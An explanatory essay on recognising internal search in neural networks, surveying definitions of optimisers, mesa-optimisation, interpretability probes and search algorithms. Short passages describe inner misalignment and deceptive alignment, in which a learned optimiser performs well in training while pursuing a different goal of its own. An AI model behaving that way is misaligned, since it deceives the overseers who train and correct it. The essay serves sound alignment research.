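# Recognising internal search or optimisation in a neural network

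## Optimised systems, optimisers and why the difference matters

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training is a search for good values of those numbers. An algorithm, usually gradient descent, changes them little by little so that the network's outputs score better on a measure its designers chose, such as the share of games won. The finished network is an optimised system, because a search shaped it. Good results alone do not show whether the network also carries out a search of its own each time it runs.

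A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few fixed rules. It completes a line of three where possible, blocks the opponent's line where necessary, and otherwise picks a square based on the marks already on the board. It never compares lines of play. A different program could search instead, listing every legal move, following each to the end of the game and playing the one with the best guaranteed result, and it would never lose either. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the game to argue that training does not always need to produce a network that searches, since a simple learned algorithm that implements the rules is enough. They distinguish what a system is *optimised* to do (its purpose) from what it *optimises* for, if anything (its goal).

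### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The elements may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies.

The search space is the range of options open to the system, such as the legal moves in tic-tac-toe or the continuations that follow from them. To search it, a system must examine several options and choose between them based on what it finds, which a system following the fixed rules never does. The objective function gives each option a score, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The objective is explicitly represented only if this scoring is a working part of the system's internal computation. An objective that an observer attributes to the system because its behaviour serves some end does not qualify.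 Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through possible parameters, and so does a planning algorithm that searches through possible plans. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. Definitions based on a system's results face objections of their own.

Explicit representation is the hardest part to check. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described to Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, a maze solver written by a bad programmer. A variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and a function named "my_maximizer" minimises whatever it receives. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the named utility, and that a tool which displayed the names without the implementation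 would mislead its user. A trained network is harder to check than this program because nobody has named its parts.

When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the training algorithm is called the base optimiser, and the loss or reward it uses to select the network's parameters is the base objective. The network is called a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in its own search is its mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the network is one level below the training algorithm. The mesa-optimiser is the whole trained model, not a small agent inside it. Designers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training finds.

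Many trained models have no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that a table storing a separately learned answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimiser. They place TreeQN, a game-playing network with a built-in tree search, at the other extreme. Most networks of interest lie between the two, where the definition is less helpful. For example, a network might score all the legal moves at once and output the one with the highest score. It has options, scores and a selection, but it may have computed every score by a rule of thumb, without examining where any move leads. If something like an objective is scattered over millions of parameters, it is also unclear how concentrated it would have to be to count as explicitly represented.

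Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser and that it would be hard to evaluate whether a given model is a mesa-optimiser, because researchers can read so little from a network's internals. In a footnote, they say they assume search is enough structure to produce coherent objectives, though it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. Asked on AXRP how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, Hubinger said "I have no idea," but guessed that most systems of the time were not. He thought OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was probably a collection of heuristics, meaning rules that map features of a situation straight to an action. Selection by the training process would explain why the agents looked as if they were trying to win, without any internal goal.

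### What depends on finding one

There is a theoretical reason to expect search in some networks, and it also explains why tic-tac-toe is an unpromising place to look. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, one for each halving of the space of options. Let a task contain N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and let training have P bits to spend. Training spends f(x) of these on building a network that can do x bits of search for itself in each situation. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's rules, and training has to divide them among all N situations. Each situation then receives

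(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. If every further bit of search in the network costs training more than the last, this sum is largest where f′(x) = N. It pays to move work into the network until one more bit of search there costs N bits of training. With few situations that point comes early, perhaps before any search at all; in a varied environment it comes late. The paper presents this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It describes a pressure, and only an examination of actual networks can show whether training has responded to it.

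The main worry about mesa-optimisers is a mismatch of objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching something red agrees with it in every training maze. If the agent has learned to search for routes to red things, then in a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects it will efficiently find its way to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem, which can arise only if the agent has a mesa-objective. An agent without one might still drift towards red objects by habit. But it would not be able to search for a new route when its habitual one was closed, and a forecast of its behaviour would have to start from its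 habits.

Search also changes which responses a system can produce. Heuristics repeat responses that did well in training, while a search scores the available options and picks the best, even if nothing in training resembled that option. Search can therefore handle unfamiliar situations, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that it can also lead to "extremal actions outside the scope of its intended behavior", because when the objective omits something people care about, the highest-scoring option may sacrifice it.

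A well-founded finding that a network does not search would therefore weaken every argument that depends on a mesa-objective, including the argument about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser performs well on the base objective as a means to a different objective of its own. Other dangers would remain, such as a badly chosen base objective and heuristics that fail in new conditions, and Hubinger said on AXRP that mesa-optimisers are not the only models that concern him. Such a finding is also hard to establish. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside networks), that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They count verifying absence among the tasks for which mechanistic interpretability is most needed. Finding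 that a network does search does not show that the search's objective is benign.

### How to examine the inside of a network

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with the input. A forward pass is one run from input to output. A tic-tac-toe network might take in the nine squares as numbers and output a score for each move. If it searched within a single forward pass, its activations would have to encode several options and some evaluation of them, and its weights would have to carry out the comparison.

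A probe tests what the activations encode. To find out whether the tic-tac-toe network encodes a threat by the opponent, a researcher runs it on many boards, records the activations h at some layer, and labels each board according to whether it contains a threat. The researcher then fits a small model to predict the label from h. In the most common kind, the linear probe, the prediction depends only on a weighted sum of the activations, Wh + b. High accuracy on boards that were not used to fit the probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one may compute the property from information that the network never combined. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control in which the labels are random. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about the network.

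Probes only read, whereas the other two basic tools intervene. Ablation removes part of the network's activity, for instance by setting some activations to zero or to their average value, and lets the rest of the forward pass proceed. Activation patching replaces them with the values they had on a different input. If the researcher copies activations from a board with a threat on the left into a run on a board with a threat on the right, and the network now blocks on the left, the copied activations carried information that the network uses. Both tools measure an effect of the same form,

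s = M(original run) − M(run with the part S replaced),

where M is some number taken from the output, such as the score of the correct move. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) joins the two approaches. It first uses a probe to find the direction w in which the activations encode a property, then removes that component from them,

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

An experiment on verb tense shows why intervention is needed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did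 about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the pre-trained numerical representations of words that the networks started with. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

Tense was useless for that task, but a network can also fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a language model gave a wrong answer, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

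*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes a case closer to search, a network that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slow and one fast. By the last update, linear probes could predict with about 90% accuracy whether a cell was correct and whether a row, column or box broke the rules. That looks like evaluation, the part of a search that ranks options. Yet removing the directions the probes had found hurt performance no more than removing random directions. Cruder interventions on the slow state had large effects. Setting it to zero at every step cut the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3%, and patching in the slow state from a different puzzle pulled the output towards that puzzle's constraints, even overwriting some of the digits given at the start.

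The patching result shows that the slow state holds information about the particular puzzle and that the network relies on it, though not that the network compares alternative solutions. The failed removal is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not prove that information went unused, because a network may hold it in several places or reach the same output another way. The Sudoku network may not have used the record of broken rules that the probes could read, or it may have used another copy.

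## The bottle cap and the liver: judging by results

Because a network's internals are hard to interpret, one could try to identify optimisers by what they achieve. One natural definition is that a system optimises an objective to the extent that results score much higher on that objective than they would if the system did not exist or acted randomly. This definition can be applied without looking inside the system. If a chess program wins nine games in ten, and random legal moves in its place would win almost none, the program is optimising for wins by this definition.

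Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued in 2018 that things which plainly do not optimise can meet this definition. His first example, which he owes largely to the researcher Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. If the cap were missing or loose, or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The objective "water inside the bottle" scores much higher because of the cap, so the cap counts as optimising for it under the definition. Filan responds that the cap is just a rigid object that has been optimised to keep water in, and that the optimiser is whoever designed it.

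### Measuring a result in bits

In *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, two essays from 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar intuition into a number. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences, and find what share of them is at least as good as the outcome that occurred. The system's optimisation power, in bits, is

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good / number of possible outcomes).

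In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an outcome that ranks second out of eight scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

Suppose the lid's material could be arranged in 1,024 ways, and 4 of these, including the actual lid, keep the water in equally well and the rest do worse. The lid then scores −log₂(4/1,024) = 8 bits, even though it performs no search over the other 1,023 arrangements.

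Yudkowsky presents a high score as strong evidence that some optimisation process produced the outcome. That is true of the bottle cap, which people designed. But the score does not show where or when the optimisation took place, which is the point in dispute for neural networks. A trained network that wins at chess scores many bits. They could come from training's search over the network's weights, from a search the network carries out during the game, or from both. Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast for the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimisation once, when they built it, whereas the machine has to optimise afresh in every game.

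The score also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Plain counting treats every outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution, which estimates what happens if the system does not act. If the default for the lid is a random arrangement of plastic, its score is still 8 bits. If the default is whatever comes off a factory's production line, and half of those lids seal properly, the same lid scores 1 bit. One reader of that essay imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by the presser's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits for the same finger movement, because the measure depends on the outcome and not on how anyone reached it.

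### Simpler descriptions, and the liver

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky adds a condition to the score. He says it is useful to treat something as an optimiser only if stating its goals and its power shortens the total description of what it does, and no description without goals does better. We don't need to say that a coin which always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is just as informative. The bottle cap fails the condition in the same way, because "a rigid object of this shape" already predicts what it does and adding a goal would not improve the prediction.

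Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison precise. They describe a system either as a device, which is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tends to pick the outputs that score best on some utility function. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged with weights fixed in advance, and let A be the same quantity for the agent descriptions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

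P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

In one version, a device description ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter descriptions count for more. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newtonian physics does better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

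Their last example shows why this method cannot settle whether a network searches. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, maps a position to a move and plays at a high level even without the tree search that AlphaGo normally adds. Orseau and colleagues call it "entirely reactive", yet they think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so its result would be the same whether or not the network's layers did some search of their own.

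Filan accepts that the cap fails Yudkowsky's full definition, but he is uncomfortable with the reason. Some systems fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that anyone with their source code could easily predict. These systems are best described mechanically, but he thinks they should surely still count as optimisers. He also offers his liver as a counterexample meant to avoid the reply about simplicity.

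It seems wrong to say that Filan's liver is optimising his bank balance, even though it does close to the best it can for it. If the liver were absent or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing and have much less money in the bank. As long as the rest of his body works as it does, it is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver is complex and hard to describe physically, so no short physical description competes with "it maximises his bank balance", whereas "a rigid object" did for the bottle cap. But the liver breaks down substances in the blood, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. Filan explains its connection with his income through evolution, which favoured bodies that survive and reproduce. A working liver helps with that, and so does having money.

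A defender of the simplicity condition could answer that the goal of a high bank balance predicts very little about a liver without a long account of how bodies work and how the liver's owner earns a living. That answer has some force, but the defender still has to explain why health or digestion is a better choice of goal than money, and a definition based only on results doesn't explain that.

### An optimiser that fails the test

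The cap and the liver meet the definition without optimising for the objective in question. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described an optimiser that does not meet it, borrowing the structure from a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one example, a woman decides to shoot someone and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates, and she seems responsible for the shooting even though she could not have done otherwise.

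In Filan's version, he is playing Go by imagining what would happen after various moves and choosing the ones that make him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, unnoticed, and will take over if Filan starts to play very badly or vanishes. If Filan's side wins 70% of its games when he plays and would win 95% with Shin, then removing Filan, or randomly rearranging his parts, raises his side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. By the counterfactual definition, he is not optimising for a win and might even count as optimising for a loss, although he is comparing moves by their consequences throughout.

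One reader replied that if Filan wanted his side to win by any means, keeping Shin from the board was a failure of optimisation, but he might still be optimising well for a different goal, such as winning by himself. The reader acknowledged that the goals considered have to be simple, because otherwise any behaviour could be called perfect optimisation for exactly that behaviour.

Even then, the same reader saw a problem with mistaken agents. A woman has lived all her life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly, but the button destroys them. Judged by results, she is optimising for the destruction of paintings. To avoid that conclusion, an observer has to consider what she could reasonably believe. The observer can assume the same prior beliefs for every agent,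 which makes agents with other beliefs look foolish, or try to extract her own beliefs, which means looking inside instead of judging by results.

### Repairs to the definition

Readers of Filan's original essay suggested several ways to save a definition based on results. One was to follow the chain of causes. The liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so it is better to call it an optimiser of health. But it affects health only through the chemicals it processes and releases, and if we keep following the chain, every object optimises only its own immediate physical effects. A penalty for complex objectives would stop this regress, but an objective's complexity depends on the vocabulary of the person describing it. To a layperson, "keeps its owner healthy" is by far the simplest account of a liver, while a medical scientist may find the list of chemical functions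 nearly as simple and far more accurate. Both repairs help an observer choose between objectives, but neither helps establish whether the liver considers alternatives, which is just as doubtful if its objective is health.

Another proposal was to require some awareness of the state of the world, at least two possible behaviours, and a link between awareness and behaviour that tends to increase the objective. This excludes the bottle cap, which has no senses and only one behaviour. It also excludes the liver, because the blood it responds to carries very little information about a bank balance. But a thermostat still qualifies, using a single fixed rule to turn a heater on or off according to the temperature.

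Another suggestion compares an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms. People could not expect to remove the superintelligent cap, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only as long as nobody tries very hard to remove it. On this view, a genuine optimiser succeeds across a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. However, it is hard to decide how to count and weigh those circumstances. A simple count could class boulders as optimisers, because they are better than people at staying where they are in most conditions that either is likely to meet.

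Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of optimisation on robustness. It treats the optimiser and what it optimises as parts of one closed physical system. That system is an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad range of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. The term "optimising system", unlike "optimised system", describes what the system does now rather than how it came about.

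A program that runs gradient descent is a good example of an optimising system. Its targets are the parameter settings at which no small change would reduce the loss, and it can reach one from many starting points. It will probably still reach a target if someone changes the parameters with a debugger halfway through, but it will probably break if they change its other variables, so it is robust only to certain disturbances. An optimising system is more powerful the more disturbance it can withstand and the smaller its target set is.

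A capped bottle is not an optimising system by this definition, because it does not end up full from a broad range of starting states. The cap keeps in water that is already there, but it does not fill an empty bottle or bring back what has spilled. Filan thinks the definition also gives the right answer about his Go game, at least if his opponent is weaker than he is.

Flint's definition applies to a system as a whole, so it does not identify which part does the optimising. This is an advantage for the liver, because the awkward question of what the liver itself optimises no longer arises, but it is a serious limitation for a neural network. If a robot's network brings it back to its charger from anywhere in a building, even after someone has moved it, then the robot, the network and the building together form an optimising system, whether the network compares routes or follows a fixed rule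 for each room. The definition also covers very simple systems, such as a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on its side and returns there after a push. *Defining optimization*, a page on the research wiki of Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, tends to accept that consequence and describes agents as the more interesting class of optimisers.

The definition can also be applied inside the network, to the activations as they change from layer to layer. Kees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, object that an image classifier would then seem to qualify, because it starts from a huge range of possible images and narrows them layer by layer to a probability distribution concentrated on a single label. This does not seem to be what worries people about mesa-optimisation. The lack of a single target label for all images would not disqualify the classifier,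 because a planner also arrives at different plans for different problems. Convergence on a small set of outputs does not show whether a network has compared alternatives against an objective, as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires.

### Whether "optimiser" is only an observer's description

Perhaps all these difficulties arise because there is no fact about which systems are optimisers, only about which descriptions are useful to whom. Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He calls his condition about simpler descriptions "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", and remarks that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning goals. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we can legitimately ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He calls this way of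 treating a system the intentional stance.

One of Filan's readers argued that optimisers exist only in the minds of the people who describe them. The reader compared bacteria, which move towards sugar, divide and die, to bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which appear, travel along a pressure gradient, grow, split and vanish at the surface. People do not attribute aims to the bubbles, because they know how bubbles work and can make them at will. The reader thought that people who understood a bacterium completely would not attribute aims to it either.

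Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give a more careful argument that does not rely on ignorance. They take four standard conditions on agency and argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice before applying any of them. An agent needs a boundary, but the boundary around a learning program could enclose its whole neural network and random-number generator, or just the network's last few layers. An agent must be the source of its actions, and whether it is depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. It needs a goal, but a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having that goal, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Finally, it must adapt, and whether a fixed rule from inputs to actions does so depends on whether any change of output counts as adaptation or only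 a change in the rule. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame that settles these choices, though their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical study of what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, also questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

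The bottle cap shows how much judging by results can depend on the frame. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure on Dennett's idea. It uses the hypothesis that a system pursues a given goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the average log-probability this hypothesis gives to the system's behaviour, minus the average from random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting version of the hypothesis gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

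The same cap can get different scores depending on how an observer models it. If the observer models it as having only one possible behaviour, there is nothing to predict and the score is 0. If the observer treats the 1,024 arrangements of the cap's material as its options and keeping the water in as its goal, the best hypothesis gives each of the 4 good arrangements a probability of 1/4. The score is then log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/1,024) = 8 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

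*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of the system. This will not persuade anyone who already accepts that conclusion. Filan's reply to the reader with the bubbles is stronger. He can understand an implementation of the UCB algorithm down to the physical level and reproduce it at will, yet it still seems to him to be an optimisation algorithm.

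UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as a row of slot machines. In its standard form it computes for each option i, at round t,

average payoff of i so far + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times it has tried i. It then picks the option with the highest total. The second term favours options it has rarely tried. Someone who knows all these numbers can predict the next choice by arithmetic, without a word about goals, but the program still scores every option and selects one by its score.

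This argument refutes the claim that optimisation disappears once somebody understands it. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same complaint about definitions that rest on an observer's surprise: "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". The argument does not refute Abel and colleagues, because somebody still has to decide what counts as an option, a score and a selection. But once researchers have chosen a network, a single forward pass and a definition of search that some networks don't satisfy, whether the pass contains a search is a fact about the network, and the researchers can be wrong about it.

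### A definition that can be checked from the code

Filan regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, and he wants a definition of optimisation that refers to the algorithm's internal details. He considers gradient ascent an optimisation algorithm because he can tell that each of its steps improves the objective a little. Ideally, anyone could tell from a program's source code whether it optimises, without running it.

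His reason is that someone might train and deploy a mesa-optimiser without realising it, and the system might then steer the world somewhere strange and unwelcome. One purpose of a definition is to help people avoid running such systems, so a test that requires running them comes too late. Flint's definition still has this problem because it depends on how a system behaves under disturbance. Definitions based on the intentional stance fail altogether, since anyone who has the code can compute the behaviour mechanically.

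A trained network's architecture and weights are the counterpart of source code. Probes, ablation and activation patching reveal more than results do, but they all require forward passes, so they too fall short of the static test Filan had in mind. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that its main contribution was to ask for a good definition that avoids the counterexamples. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one that would let people determine statically whether a given controller was an optimiser. *Defining optimization* likewise reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

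## A route planner and a lookup table: the same answers from different mechanisms

For very small programs, the code does show whether there is a search. Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest route from S to G. The route through town A costs 1 to reach A and 5 from there to G. The route through town B costs 3 and then 1. A planner adds up both routes, gets 6 and 4, and outputs "go to B". A lookup table outputs its stored answer, "go to B".

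If the 5 becomes a 2, the route through A totals 3, so the planner switches to A, while the table still sends the traveller to B. Changing the map tells the two programs apart here only because the table is so small. If each of the four numbers can be any whole number from 1 to 5, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible maps, and someone could run the planner on all of them and store its answers in a table with 625 rows. The table would also copy the planner's choice on the 85 maps where the two routes tie. No test using maps in this range could then tell the two programs apart.

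Enough of these tests can still rule out cruder programs. One such program goes to whichever town is cheaper to reach, and to A if they are equal. It gets the original map wrong because it picks A, which costs 1 to reach, over B, which costs 3. But it is right on 420 of the 540 maps where one route is cheaper, so a researcher who tried only a few maps could mistake it for the planner.

Inputs outside the range do separate the planner from the table. If a road costs 6, the planner adds it up as before and the table has no row for it. Evan Hubinger said on AXRP (2021) that "search generalizes really well", which is one of his reasons for expecting training to produce it. However, a right answer outside the range does not prove that a program compares routes. Another program could compute the single sum

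(S to A) + (A to G) − (S to B) − (B to G)

and go to B if the result is positive. On the original map the sum is 1 + 5 − 3 − 1 = 2, so it goes to B. This program is right for any costs at all, and one artificial neuron could run it, yet it never needs to hold the total for either route.

A network's size also helps distinguish a planner from a table, especially on bigger maps. Twelve roads with five possible costs each make 5¹² = 244,140,625 maps. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can hold only 32 million bits, so it cannot store a separate answer for every map, whereas the planner's code would hardly grow. Kees and janus make a similar point about chess in *Searching for Search*: a program that searches can be much shorter than the book of openings it would reproduce, though it takes more computation to run. A small network therefore cannot be a plain table of answers, but it could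 still work without search, because a good set of heuristics can also be short.

The planner and the table differ in their mechanisms. The planner's memory holds the number 4, its total for the route through B. If a researcher overwrites it with a 7 during a run, the planner goes to A, because that route's total of 6 is now lower. The table stores only answers, with no totals to overwrite or compare, so a researcher who changes a stored answer changes the output for just one map.

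### The components of a search

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four components that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states; a transition model, which defines the states that each action can reach; a heuristic function, which decides which states to expand (follow further); and a value function, which chooses the final plan. Here, a heuristic guides the search rather than replacing it. The route planner and two standard search algorithms implement these components as follows.

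| Component | Route planner | A* | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | S, A, B and G | places on the map | positions in the game |
| Transition model | the list of roads | the list of roads | the rules of the game, or a learned model of them |
| Expansion heuristic | none, since it follows every road | lowest cost so far plus estimated cost to go | a formula that favours high values and rarely tried moves |
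| Value function | total cost | actual cost of the finished route | estimates passed back to the first move |

A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. Suppose h is 1 at both towns, because no road costs less than 1. On the original map, A has f = 1 + 1 = 2 and B has f = 3 + 1 = 4. A* therefore extends the route through A first and reaches G at a cost of 6. The partial route to B still looks better at 4, so A* extends that too, reaches G at a cost of 4 and chooses B.

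On the changed map, the route through A reaches G with a total of 3. This is lower than the estimate of 4 for B, so A* stops without checking the road from B to G. Because A* rejects the route through B on an estimate alone, a researcher who expected every search to contain a total for each complete route would not recognise this one.

Monte Carlo tree search suits games with too many continuations to examine in full. It runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, estimates how good that position is, and uses that estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. It commonly chooses moves during a simulation with a version of the UCB rule for slot machines. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a version of the search for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto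 targets. The program combined an exact model of the game with a neural network trained on 100 million examples to estimate a position's value. After the simulations, it made the move with the highest value from the current position. The components overlap here because the same estimates guide both the expansion of the tree and the final choice.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had earlier defined search as a procedure that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The evaluation may use rough rules or partial models and need not specify an exact future state. The most important requirement is that the system explicitly represents competing plans and selects among them.

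They distinguish this from having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions. A table row that reads "go to B, then to G" contains a plan without search. A* passes the test even on the changed map, because "go to B" counts as a partial plan. The program with the single sum gives the same answers as the planner but fails because it does not represent the two routes separately. Largely the same research group wrote both lists of requirements, but it reached different conclusions about one Sokoban-playing network in the two papers.

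### Binary search, gradient descent and a thermostat

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 entries to one. The algorithm does not score the entries and pick the best, or predict outcomes. It fits the 2024 definition by Taufeeque and colleagues only if each half of the list counts as a partial plan, with a value of 1 if it could contain the entry and 0 otherwise. Rubi Hudson's essay *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) nevertheless treats binary search as a good example of search.

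Gradient descent is harder to leave out, because Hubinger and colleagues use it as a standard example of an optimiser. To minimise (x − 3)², it can start at x = 0 and repeatedly subtract a quarter of the slope, 2(x − 3). This takes it to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, halving the distance to 3 each time. It has one candidate at a time and never compares two. It needs to compute only the slope, not the score (x − 3)².

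In this example, each step is equivalent to replacing x with x/2 + 1.5. A researcher who found that rule inside a network would see a halving and an addition, but no objective. Anyone who counts gradient descent as search must therefore either accept that the objective of a search may not appear as a separate quantity, or require that the network compute the slope explicitly.

A represented goal is not enough to show that a system searches. A thermostat may explicitly represent its target, say 20°, but it generates no options and predicts nothing. A more elaborate thermostat could predict the temperature in ten minutes with the heater on and with it off. If the room is at 18° and the predictions are 21° and 17°, it would choose "on", because 21° is closer to 20°. This thermostat searches over two actions, whereas the ordinary one gives the same answer by a fixed rule.

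### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the word "optimiser" covers two clusters of systems. A selection process can construct any option in its search space and get direct feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs an option and scores it. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile constantly adjusts its course, but it flies a single path, and each adjustment affects which paths remain open. To judge how small a target it hit, an observer has to imagine the paths it did not take.

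Hubinger and colleagues restrict their definition to selection. Demski accepts excluding bottle caps, but points out that the definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent internal representation of a target. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is, but if it calculates its course by a formula, without trying out options, it still has no goal in the sense required for a mesa-optimiser. Demski thinks such controllers could be severely misaligned, though they would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

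A chess program is a controller that contains a selection process. Each move it plays is final, but it chooses the move by trying out many in its model of the game. Similarly, the route planner can compare both routes on the map before the traveller takes only one. If the map is wrong about the road from A to G, the journey can be too expensive even if the planner compares the routes correctly. Demski treats this as the difference between success inside a model and success in the world.

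Selection and control are hard to separate exactly, even on a sliding scale based on the resources each evaluation takes. On that scale, a search can try fewer options as evaluations take more resources, until it has to commit to one without trying any, which is pure control. But game-tree search still looks like selection despite its imperfect evaluations, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

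Demski also considers whether earlier choices affect later ones. Pulling a lever in a row of slot machines does not change the machines, so by this test the problem would be selection. Demski classes it as control, because every pull wins or loses real money. That suggests another criterion, which is whether every result counts or only the final one. Demski finds this the best criterion so far, but evolution is a counterexample, because it seems to be selection even though it works continuously in the real world.

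Searches also contain control. A* has to choose which partial route to extend next, and it cannot recover the computing time it uses on a poor one. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. Hudson treats them as the ends of a continuum, and notes that an observer could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". The same description fits almost anything that can produce more than one output, but it is informative about the mechanism only if the system represents the options and evaluates them before it acts.

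### An objective that changes with every call

The requirement that an objective be explicitly represented becomes unclear if the route planner takes its destination as an input, which could be G on one run and H on the next. The planner stores the destination and compares routes to it during each run, but has no destination between runs.

Gradient descent is also, in general, a function with two inputs, GD(f, o), where f is the thing to improve and o is the objective. Fixing the objective gives a function with one input, GDₒ(f). A training run uses this second function because its designers choose one loss and keep it.

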